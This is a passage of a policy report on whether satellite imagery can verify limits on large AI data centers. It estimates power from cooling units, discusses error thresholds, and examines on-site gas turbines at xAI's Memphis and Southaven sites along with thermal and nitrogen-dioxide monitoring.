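The most detailed public test of this method on a site under construction is the Federation of American Scientists' study of a data center in the UAE emirate of Ajman. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the 100-megawatt project on October 15, 2024, with plans for 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. According to the company's release, published on Zawya as *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, workers had broken ground, the project was on track for completion in 15 months, and the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

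The analyst collected eight free images dated from May 3, 2024 to November 13, 2025 and compared them with the company's statements. Six images came from Google Earth, and two came from Sentinel-2 at 10-meter resolution.

| Date | What the image showed |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards, vehicles and temporary storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed ground |
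| November 16, 2024 | The dark line was the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | Thin metal supports over much of the building, but not at its eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof well under way |

The image from the day before the announcement was blurry, but it supported the first claim by showing that workers had broken ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in another statement that the steel structures were "now complete", as TradeArabia reported. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that this does not appear to be accurate.

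The April 3 image is not enough to prove that, because it was taken 18 days before the statement and builders can do a lot in that time. The later images are better evidence, because they show that the eastern end of the building still had bare foundations and no visible frame four months after the company called the steel complete. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The phrase could also describe steel that a factory had finished but nobody had yet put up, though most readers would have understood it to mean a standing frame.

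The evidence against the opening date is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what a phrase means. The building was still getting its roof in November 2025, so it was not a working data center in September. By April, Khazna had moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. The original dates are also consistent with each other only if the 15 months began around the middle of 2024, when the construction yards were already there. Fifteen months from the announcement would end in January 2026.

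Ajman is a good test of whether free satellite images can check a construction schedule, and they did well. It doesn't test whether they can identify an AI data center, because the company had announced the project and its purpose. The images also couldn't confirm the 100 megawatts. The dispute over the steel shows that "breaking ground" and "initial phase" are too vague to enforce in a moratorium, whereas images can show whether a roof or a row of cooling units is present.

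### Buildings that don't fit the pattern

Amazon's standard data center is the hardest known large site to recognize. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, but, according to Epoch AI, it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Analysts can still recognize it because Amazon repeats the design and the rows of generators are visible. The repeated design would not help them find a site that a government was hiding, because the government would not copy a design that analysts already knew.

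Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical as engineers pack more power into each cabinet. That is likely for companies that want the fastest and cheapest computers. A state trying to avoid detection could instead spread its chips over more floor space and cool them less conspicuously. This would cost more and sacrifice some performance, which might be acceptable for a small secret site but less so for a gigawatt one.

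Converted buildings cause a different problem because they skip the early stages of construction, such as clearing land for the main hall and putting up its frame and roof. xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory, and Epoch AI notes that it reportedly finished the computing cluster in 122 days. A satellite passing every five days would still have flown over about 24 times in that period, and the new cooling units and substations were easy to see. But an observer watching for cleared land would have missed the project until that equipment appeared. Smaller data centers in existing offices or factories may never show distinctive features, so the Federation of American Scientists limits its method mostly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

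Telling an AI data center from other data centers is harder than telling a data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's three features are cooling equipment, generators and substations, which ordinary data centers also have. For example, the Federation of American Scientists illustrates chillers with photographs of two buildings, in Chicago and in Slough, England, that rent space to many customers. Outdoor cooling is therefore weaker evidence of AI than the density of AI cabinets suggests.

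A very large power supply does not prove that a site is an AI data center. The Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That is far more than most AI sites use, yet its computers only mine cryptocurrency. Miners can usually tolerate a power cut, so they tend not to install backup generators, which might help an analyst tell a mine from an AI data center. That difference will shrink if AI companies keep installing fewer generators.

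Power per square meter of building may be a better clue. Colossus has a reported capacity of 300 megawatts and a main building of about 73,000 square meters, which gives roughly 4 kilowatts per square meter. Each building at Abilene has a little over 3. But Ajman, which its owner also describes as built for AI, would have only about 1, not counting cooling, if the announced 100,000 square meters is the building's size. Because AI sites vary this much, a low figure can't rule out AI, and neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists proposes a cutoff.

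The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists wrote its study partly in response, and agrees with them on this point. An operator could also replace ordinary servers with AI chips without changing the exterior, as long as the power and cooling were sufficient, so a correct identification might later become wrong. A limit based on size alone would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict cloud computing companies and Bitcoin miners that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

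## Estimating a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment

Checking a limit on data center power requires a power figure for each site, but only the operator and the electricity company have the meter readings. The best public substitute is an estimate based on counting the site's cooling fans. A site can't run for long if its computers produce more heat than the cooling equipment can remove, so the capacity of that equipment limits how much power the computers can use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Denain of Epoch AI says the group tries to estimate power first because computing capacity and cost follow from it, and that the group often has little information about power apart from the cooling equipment.

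### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity, meaning the amount of heat it can remove, from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. It derived its formulas from manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, using regression, a statistical method that fits a line or curve to data. The formula for air-cooled chillers is based on the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

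The analyst counts the units at a site and applies two more formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

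An observer can't see the peak PUE either. Unless it has evidence of another value, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09, but the peak is higher than the average because cooling takes the most power on hot summer days. Using 1.4 where 1.2 is correct would make the estimate of facility power a sixth too high.

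Epoch AI's worked example is a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up shows 7 cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives these 14 fans a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts each. A permit document for the site offers a check, because it states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

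144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, probably partly by luck. In an image with 30-centimeter resolution, misjudging the diameter of a 5.5-meter fan by one pixel is an error of about 5 percent. If capacity is proportional to the fan's area, that error alone changes the capacity estimate by about 11 percent.

The permit confirms the cooling capacity, but not the IT power. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts implies 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists 79 megawatts for each of the three working buildings. Either the building in the example has more than twice the cooling its computers need, or 79 megawatts is much too low. Spare towers for breakdowns and heat waves could explain some of the difference. An analyst with only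 the photograph would have estimated more than double the IT power that Epoch AI lists. A treaty that caps power would therefore have to specify whether spare cooling counts toward the cap.

### How large the errors are

According to the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, because capacity depends on operating conditions as well as size. For example, a cooling tower removes more heat when the water entering it is hotter, and a photograph doesn't show the water temperature.

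Actual errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 megawatts, that range is about 360 to 700 megawatts.

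The 77 to 118 percent range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for a group of new sites before anyone outside the companies knew their actual capacities.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which it calls in line with the published figure of 300. But a cap of 400 megawatts would fall within that range, so the cooling equipment alone couldn't show whether Colossus exceeded it.

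The Federation came closer to 300 megawatts by looking at substations. In 2024 the local utility had labeled a satellite image with the planned capacity of one new substation, 150 megawatts. A later image showed another of about the same size, so the Federation's analyst assumed it could also supply 150. The utility's announcements roughly agreed, with 142 megawatts from the first substation and another 150 expected for the site. This method worked well only because the utility had published a figure for the first substation, and it left out power from the site's own gas turbines.

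A much larger error came from the misidentified condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site, for which the cooling tower formula gave 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's analysts could tell that this figure was implausible, but they might well have believed the result if the same mistake had turned 400 megawatts into 600. The model gives no estimate for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

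### What the images can't show about chips

Heim and Pilz doubted that satellite images could show the number and type of chips in a data center. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they also thought power consumption was hard to estimate from the images, which limits how well anyone can use them to track the spread of computing power.

Epoch AI's first estimates, published in November 2025, show that analysts can often estimate power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, at least for buildings with visible cooling that nobody is trying to disguise. Power consumption is harder to estimate. The Federation concedes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans are spinning, and it treats the results as approximations of capacity rather than measurements of use.

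The type of chip doesn't come from the images at all. Epoch AI usually infers it from who owns the building and when it opened, using data on which companies bought which chips. It assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold. A Google building that opens in early 2026 is therefore assumed to hold a mix of two recent Google chips, and a Microsoft building that was running by mid-2025 is assumed to hold Nvidia's B200. The number of chips then follows from the power:

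number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead accounts for other computing equipment in the building. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts takes up 1,740 watts of IT power. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100 gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

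Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on which chips a data center is assumed to use. Epoch AI gives the three working buildings in Omaha the same IT power, but estimates their computing capacity at about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate for the third building is much higher than for the first because it opened two years later and presumably got newer chips.

Sales records are not remote observation, and a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to hide its purchases. Even without an agreement to evade, the records have gaps. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million without a known owner. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips therefore still stand, and a limit that satellites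 are supposed to check should be written in megawatts, not H100-equivalents.

### Testing the method at Horinger

Most of the cases with published errors are American, but an agreement between the United States and China would need estimates that also work on Chinese sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the cooling model to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, all with nearly identical three-story buildings.

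An image from August 18, 2026 shows many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on the roofs of two buildings in the South zone. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it has no visible cooling equipment. None of this had changed for at least six months, so the North buildings were probably not waiting for more equipment. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because dense AI cabinets would need far more cooling than is visible there.

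This comparison is a good reason to count cooling units instead of measuring floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a machine learning model to estimate missing power capacities from a building's floor area and the local climate. This method is reasonable for national totals because floor area and power are highly correlated across large American data centers. But at Horinger, the model would give the North and South buildings almost the same power capacity.

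For the four apparently complete buildings in the West and South zones, the cooling model gives 286 megawatts of IT power in total. Epoch AI's database entry lists 170 megawatts for the three buildings in operation and 216 once the fourth opens, which Epoch AI expects in December 2026. Its figures seem to be lower because they are adjusted for empty cabinets. The entry cites a report that about 76 percent of the cabinets in the Horinger district are occupied, and 286 × 0.76 is about 217.

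An observer could not get the 76 percent figure from satellite images. This matters little for a cap on capacity, because Huawei could fill the empty cabinets without changing anything visible outside. The observer should therefore compare the full 286 megawatts with the cap.

It is harder to say whether 286 is accurate. Cottier and Bye check their results against Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B. The 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible. An estimate ten times too high would have failed this check, because it would imply more chips than Huawei had sold, but an estimate double the true figure would have passed.

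Their figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents for these chips is also very uncertain. They give a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000, an almost fourfold range. Horinger therefore shows that the method can be used in China and can pick out the buildings likely to hold AI chips, but it is weak evidence about the size of the errors there.

### How high an estimate must be to show a violation

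Suppose a treaty caps every data center at 500 megawatts of IT power, and analysts estimate one site at 560. If their errors are as large as Epoch AI's, they could easily get that estimate for a site that complies with the cap. A government that wants to accuse another of cheating therefore needs to know how far above 500 megawatts an estimate must be to indicate a violation.

The answer depends on how the errors are distributed. A common assumption for this kind of estimate is that they are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value follows a bell curve. If the curve is centered on zero, an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. In any bell curve, 80 percent of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center. If 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, the standard deviation is therefore

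ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263

Only 5 percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center. The estimate that a site of exactly 500 megawatts would exceed just one time in twenty is

500 × e^(1.645 × 0.263) ≈ 500 × 1.54 ≈ 770 megawatts

An estimate near 770 megawatts would thus make a government about 95 percent confident that the site exceeds the cap, if the government had no other reason to expect one capacity over another.

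Several estimates can lower this threshold. If analysts have four, each with the same typical error and each wrong for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel. Averaging the logarithms of the four estimates divides the standard deviation by the square root of four, to about 0.131:

500 × e^(1.645 × 0.131) ≈ 500 × 1.24 ≈ 620 megawatts

The table gives the chance that sites of different sizes would exceed each threshold.

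| True IT power | One estimate above 770 MW | Average of four above 620 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 5% | 5% |
| 600 MW | 17% | 40% |
| 770 MW | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 MW | 84% | Over 99% |
| 1,190 MW | 95% | Over 99% |

With one estimate, analysts are 95 percent likely to catch a site only if it is more than twice the cap. Four independent estimates would lower that threshold to about 1.5 times the cap. In either case, analysts would not reliably catch a site 20 percent over the cap.

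The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of sites, and companies have a reason to build right up to a cap. If twenty sites had exactly 500 megawatts each, an average of one estimate would exceed the threshold, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. A government would want to look again, or hear the other side's explanation, before making an accusation.

The lognormal assumption also understates the chance of large errors. It implies that fewer than one estimate in a hundred is wrong by more than a factor of two, but mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another could easily cause a larger error, and so could counting spare towers. If the 79-megawatt figure for Omaha is right, an estimate based only on the image of its cooling towers would have been off by more than that. The 770-megawatt threshold allows only for ordinary scatter, so analysts would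 still have to rule out these larger errors by other means.

### Why four estimates may be worth little more than one

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. They put facility power at between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. This agreement is encouraging, but some of the six are direct reports of the site's power, which a foreign government can't count on having.

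From images alone, an analyst might combine estimates based on the cooling equipment, substations, backup generators and floor area. But a substation's size means little without a known one to compare it with, many of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than they use at their peak, and floor area doesn't show how densely the operator has packed the chips. The 620-megawatt figure assumes that all four estimates would be as accurate as the cooling model, which is unlikely.

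Different analysts' estimates would probably share some errors as well. Averaging fan counts from four analysts, each using a different photograph, would reduce counting mistakes but not an error in a formula they all used. If cooling towers made in China remove more heat per fan than those in Epoch AI's data, every estimate for a Chinese site will be too low. A similar problem arose in the dispute over the 1974 limit on nuclear test yields, when a formula based on tests in Nevada made Soviet tests look too large.

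Shared errors raise the threshold. If the errors of the four estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the threshold is about 700 megawatts, compared with 620 if the errors are independent. Adding more estimates with the same correlation would never bring it below about 680. If all four are wrong by exactly the same proportion, the threshold is 770, the same as for a single estimate.

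Deliberate deception is worse, because it pushes every estimate in the same direction. A state that wanted to hide 300 megawatts could run hotter water through its cooling towers, leave out the backup generators and put the substation under a roof. Each of these would make the site look smaller, so the estimates might agree closely and make observers more confident in a wrong answer. According to the manufacturers' specifications, cooling equipment with a modeled capacity of 500 megawatts could remove 1,000 megawatts of heat in some conditions.

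The parties could guard against this by agreeing on a counting rule, as the superpowers did for missiles with multiple warheads. They might count every 5.5-meter fan as 30 megawatts, twice the figure from Epoch AI's model, whatever the operator says about the water temperature. That would remove most of the benefit of running the towers hot. But it would also count the building in Omaha as having more than 400 megawatts of cooling, when Epoch AI thinks the computers there can use 79 megawatts.

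## On-site generation, and capacity versus actual use

Counting a data center's cooling fans gives an estimate of the most power its computers could use. It doesn't show how much power the computers are using now, or where the electricity comes from. Governments that agreed to limit a site's power would have to decide whether the limit applied to capacity or actual use, which is harder now that some AI data centers run their own power plants.

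### Capacity, contracts and draw

Installed capacity is the most power that the equipment on a site can supply or use. Contracted grid supply is the most that the electricity company has agreed to deliver. Actual draw is the power the site is using at a given moment. An agreement could limit any of these, but some are easier to check from outside than others.

| Quantity | Outside evidence | Could remote observation verify a limit on it? |
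|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Images of cooling units, turbines and substations | Yes, with a wide margin of error |
| Contracted grid supply | The size of the substation, which is only a hint | No |
| Actual draw | Heat, exhaust gases and water vapor | Rarely, though these can show that a site is running |

The operator and the electricity company can change a supply contract without moving any equipment. Power draw has the closest link to AI development, because idle chips do no training, but it can change within minutes, and excessive draw leaves no visible trace afterwards. New turbines and cooling units are usually still there when the next satellite passes. Governments that rely on satellites would therefore do better to limit installed capacity, even though operators often install more equipment than they use.

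### Electricity that bypasses the grid

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data center's computation from the electricity that reaches it, using grid data from spies or from devices that measure grid activity. Even complete utility records would leave doubts about smaller sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, and US officials have identified 137 such mines in the country.

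Behind-the-meter generation, which is electricity produced on or beside the site, doesn't appear in the grid's records. It reaches the data center over private lines, according to Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026). Tracing the public transmission lines in a satellite image indicates only how much power the grid could deliver. A site with its own one-gigawatt power plant might have a small grid connection or none.

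In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counts 59 US data centers whose developers plan to generate a total of about 90 gigawatts on site, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers announced 92 percent of this on-site capacity after the start of 2025. They are choosing on-site generation mainly because a grid connection can take years, up to seven in one part of Virginia.

Much of this may never get built. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating in mid-2026, and 60 percent of the total consisted of announcements or early plans. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) projects 22.5 gigawatts for data centers between 2026 and 2030, or about 36 percent of the capacity US data centers will add. This is probably a better guide to what an observer would face, since it estimates what companies will build instead of adding up what they have announced.

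For now, on-site generation at data centers is mostly an American practice. BloombergNEF, a research firm, counted about 114 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power at data centers worldwide, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). If each country relied on grid data to monitor the other, China would therefore miss more than the United States would. However, the count may understate China's projects because it relies on permits, news reports and company announcements.

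On-site power is often temporary. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run without a grid connection for its first five years and may connect later. At Abilene, the gas turbines can become backup power once the grid connection is large enough. An analyst who counts only the substation will therefore tend to underestimate a young site's power use, while adding the turbines will tend to produce an overestimate at an older site, where they may only be backup.

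### How each power source looks from above

A gas turbine is larger than a backup generator and has a cylindrical exhaust stack, which looks like a circle from above. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists also identified square air filters, mushroom-shaped caps, and rows of turbines facing the same way. Some turbines come on trailers. According to Thomas, the manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install a 35-megawatt model in 14 days. An observer who looked once a month could miss the installation work but would still see the turbine afterward.

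Gas-burning piston engines are smaller, so a site needs many more of them. The Stargate Frontier project in Texas plans 620 engines to supply 2.58 gigawatts, and the El Paso site plans 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each. Analysts can count engines too. In May 2026, satellite images showed 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of a site in New Albany, Ohio. But an engine of this size is easy to confuse with a diesel backup generator, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the site depended on the grid.

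Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. They come in rows of metal cabinets and need no tall exhaust stack, so a large installation could be mistaken for a battery yard from above. Oracle and its partner plan up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico. Batteries store electricity but don't produce any, so counting them as generators overstates a site's supply. At Bowling Green, Ohio, 176 battery containers will be able to supply 339 megawatts for two hours. An analyst who added that to the site's 350-megawatt gas plant would calculate almost twice the power the site could sustain.

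Solar panels are easy to see because they take up a lot of land. Suppose that panels need 2.5 hectares per megawatt of rated power and produce a quarter of that power on average. Running a 100-megawatt data center on them around the clock would take 400 megawatts of panels, covering 10 square kilometers, plus batteries for the night. That is about 25 times the area of xAI's first Colossus site, which has three times the capacity of this data center.

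It is harder to tell which site a solar field supplies. Microsoft plans a 250-megawatt solar project in connection with its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI explains that the panels won't power the data center and are meant only to offset its use of natural gas. An analyst with only images could easily assign those 250 megawatts to the wrong site.

A power plant with several customers is probably the hardest source to attribute. A 1,000-megawatt plant looks the same whether it sends 700 or 300 megawatts to a data center, and the private line may run underground. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. A row of new turbines beside a data center, with no other large customer nearby, is much easier to attribute.

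### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case of on-site generation is at two data centers that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

Colossus 1, the first of the two, was getting 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025, 142 of them through a new substation and 8 through an older one. The local utility expected a third substation to add another 150 that fall.

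xAI didn't wait for it. The company began installing gas turbines soon after it announced the project in June 2024, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center, which represents groups that oppose the turbines, hired an aircraft to photograph the site on April 9, 2025, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. It put their total capacity at 421 megawatts, as Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports. That is almost three times what the grid was supplying.

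Accounts differ on what permits xAI had. The Federation of American Scientists writes that officials offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that the other turbines violated them. According to the law center's timeline, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines only in January 2025 and received it on July 2. The timeline is more convincing, because the county health department said in response to a records request in August 2024 that it had no permits for the site. xAI therefore probably had no permitted turbines in April 2025.

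The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. On April 24 the law center flew over again with a thermal camera and found that at least 33 were hot. The images showed that these turbines were on, but not how much power they were producing. At full output, 33 turbines would have supplied almost 400 megawatts, on top of 150 from the grid. Colossus 1 has a reported capacity of 300 megawatts, so many of the turbines were probably running well below full power.

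xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after a civil rights group, the NAACP, threatened to sue in June. A satellite image from October 19, 2025 showed 12, which the Federation of American Scientists takes as a sign that xAI was keeping to its limit of 15. That was true of Colossus 1. But in July an xAI affiliate had bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about 14 kilometers away, and before the end of the year it was running turbines there. A count at one address can show compliance while the same company expands at another.

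The Southaven turbines power Colossus 2, about 1.5 kilometers away across the state line. In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI over 27 of them, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. By the summer there were 69, as xAI's affiliate acknowledged in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*. That was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Black fabric on the fence hides the site from the road but not from above. Thomas identified dozens of turbines of a single trailer-mounted model in satellite images.

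Permits again did not reliably show what was on the site. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026, but construction delays kept the temporary ones running. The state later agreed to a schedule for retiring all 69 temporary turbines, starting August 18, and allowed some to run up to five months past their original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

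The disputes continued that fall. A federal court refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). Mississippi alleged that a SpaceXAI subsidiary had started building a data center in Southaven itself without the necessary water permits (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*). After a hearing on November 9 and 10, the state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

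### Heat and water vapor

A foreign government can use a thermal camera in orbit, though it can't fly one over Memphis. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, the sharpest on the commercial market. In late 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of the Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The heat from chillers and transformers was clearly visible. The picture probably dated from 2023, before the company's first satellite failed, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

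SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026. One of its first images showed a Cuban refinery operating two days before the government announced the restart. Another, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), showed an Australian gas plant "running at 50% operational capacity". SatVu doesn't explain how it got the 50 percent or how large the error might be. If satellites could do the same for data centers, they could measure how much power those centers use, but none of these first images shows a data center.

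There are reasons to expect large errors. A 5.5-meter cooling fan is less than two pixels wide in HotSat-2's images. Analysts also can't work out absolute sea-surface temperatures from the infrared band the satellite records, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Correcting for moisture in the air takes two channels at longer wavelengths, and the satellites that have them produce much coarser images. The same difficulty probably applies to estimating megawatts from a roof's temperature.

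Cooling towers add another complication because they release most of their heat as water vapor, without making any surface very hot. Removing 100 megawatts of heat this way takes about 150 tonnes of water an hour. In cold, damp weather the vapor forms a white plume that an ordinary satellite can photograph, but on a hot, dry day it may be invisible. Air-cooled chillers produce no plume. A plume is therefore good evidence that a site is running, but a site without a visible plume may be running too.

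Satellites have tracked waste heat over long distances, but from much larger sources. In a 2006 study, researchers followed warm water for up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant with a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts. Nuclear plants typically release about twice as much heat as electricity, so the plant was putting some 12,000 megawatts of heat into the sea at a single point. There seems to be no published test that estimates a data center's power use from its heat or vapor.

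### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Researchers have tested remote measurement of exhaust gases more thoroughly. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and a satellite can measure one of these, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight the gas absorbs. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates emissions from the Southaven turbines this way, using data from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers.

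In the first comparison, average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers of the site was 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the turbines started. A neighboring power plant could not explain the rise, because monitors in its smokestacks recorded only about 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour in both periods. The wind was about 15 percent weaker in 2026, but that change was too small to account for the rise.

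The researchers estimated the emission rate by averaging two weeks of images at a time, after rotating each one so that the wind always blew in the same direction. This lined up plumes too faint to see in a single image. They then subtracted Memphis's normal pollution level from before the turbines arrived. They also tested the method on seven US power plants with monitors in their smokestacks. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled up the Southaven results to correct for this.

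Neighbors had been complaining about the noise since November 2025, and a plume first appeared in December, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 in August. They rose more slowly than the number of turbines on the site, which suggests that SpaceXAI was running only part of the fleet. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a data center's generator use from orbit.

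The method has a high detection limit. Two-week estimates scatter by about 213 kilograms an hour, so a plume would need to be around 430 kilograms an hour to stand out clearly. At Southaven's rate of emissions, that is roughly 460 megawatts of turbines without pollution controls. Colossus 1, with 421 megawatts, would have been just below the limit. This fits a study mentioned in the law center's timeline, which used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3 percent after xAI arrived in Memphis.

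Pollution controls make the method almost completely ineffective. The permit for the 41 permanent turbines requires equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, and Gauld and colleagues calculate that all 41 together should emit about 47 kilograms an hour, which they say their analysis could not detect. Estimating megawatts from exhaust also requires knowing what controls the turbines have. The 870 kilograms an hour at Southaven could come from one fleet of mostly uncontrolled turbines or from about 19 plants like the one in the permit. Fuel cells would also be hard to detect because they emit about 92 percent less than turbines.

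TEMPO doesn't cover China, but GEMS, a South Korean satellite instrument, measures nitrogen dioxide over most of China every hour in daylight. An analyst could probably use the same method there after calibrating it for GEMS.

### Easier or harder to watch?

Grid monitoring is nearly useless for sites that rely on their own generators. This seriously weakens a scheme in which utilities hand over their records. It matters less for remote observation alone, which can't count on those records anyway and loses only the clues from substations and transmission lines. The observer can also look at the on-site power plant. The 69 turbines at Southaven, with a total capacity of 1,771 megawatts, stood in the open and produced a plume that a satellite could measure.

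But SpaceXAI was in a hurry and had no treaty to evade. A government that wanted to hide a site's power supply could choose fuel cells, fit pollution controls or run a line from an existing power plant. Each would take time or money, but none is unusual. American developers already plan to use fuel cells and pollution controls for commercial reasons.

Even when every turbine is visible, their combined capacity is only a loose guide to how much power the computers use. Operators need spare turbines, and turbines often run below their rated output. In spring 2025, Colossus 1 had about 570 megawatts of grid and turbine power for a site with a reported capacity of 300 megawatts. In July 2026, Colossus 2's computers needed nearly one gigawatt, or perhaps 1.3 with cooling, while the Southaven turbines could supply almost 1.8.

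Cooling equipment is still the better basis for a limit, because all the power a site uses turns into heat that it has to remove, whatever the source. Generators are more useful as a check on the cooling figure. If a site has 800 megawatts of cooling but its substation and turbines could supply only 300, the operator has either installed a lot of spare cooling or has a power source that the images don't show.

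## A moratorium on building large data centers

Checking a moratorium on large data centers takes less measurement than checking a cap on their power. An observer who sees a new data center going up doesn't need to know whether it will use 400 megawatts or 600 if the agreement forbids both. The difficulty is mostly in defining "large," "new" and "construction." American lawmakers faced the same problem in 2026, when several tried to stop data center construction in the United States.

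### Moratoria in New York, Virginia and Congress

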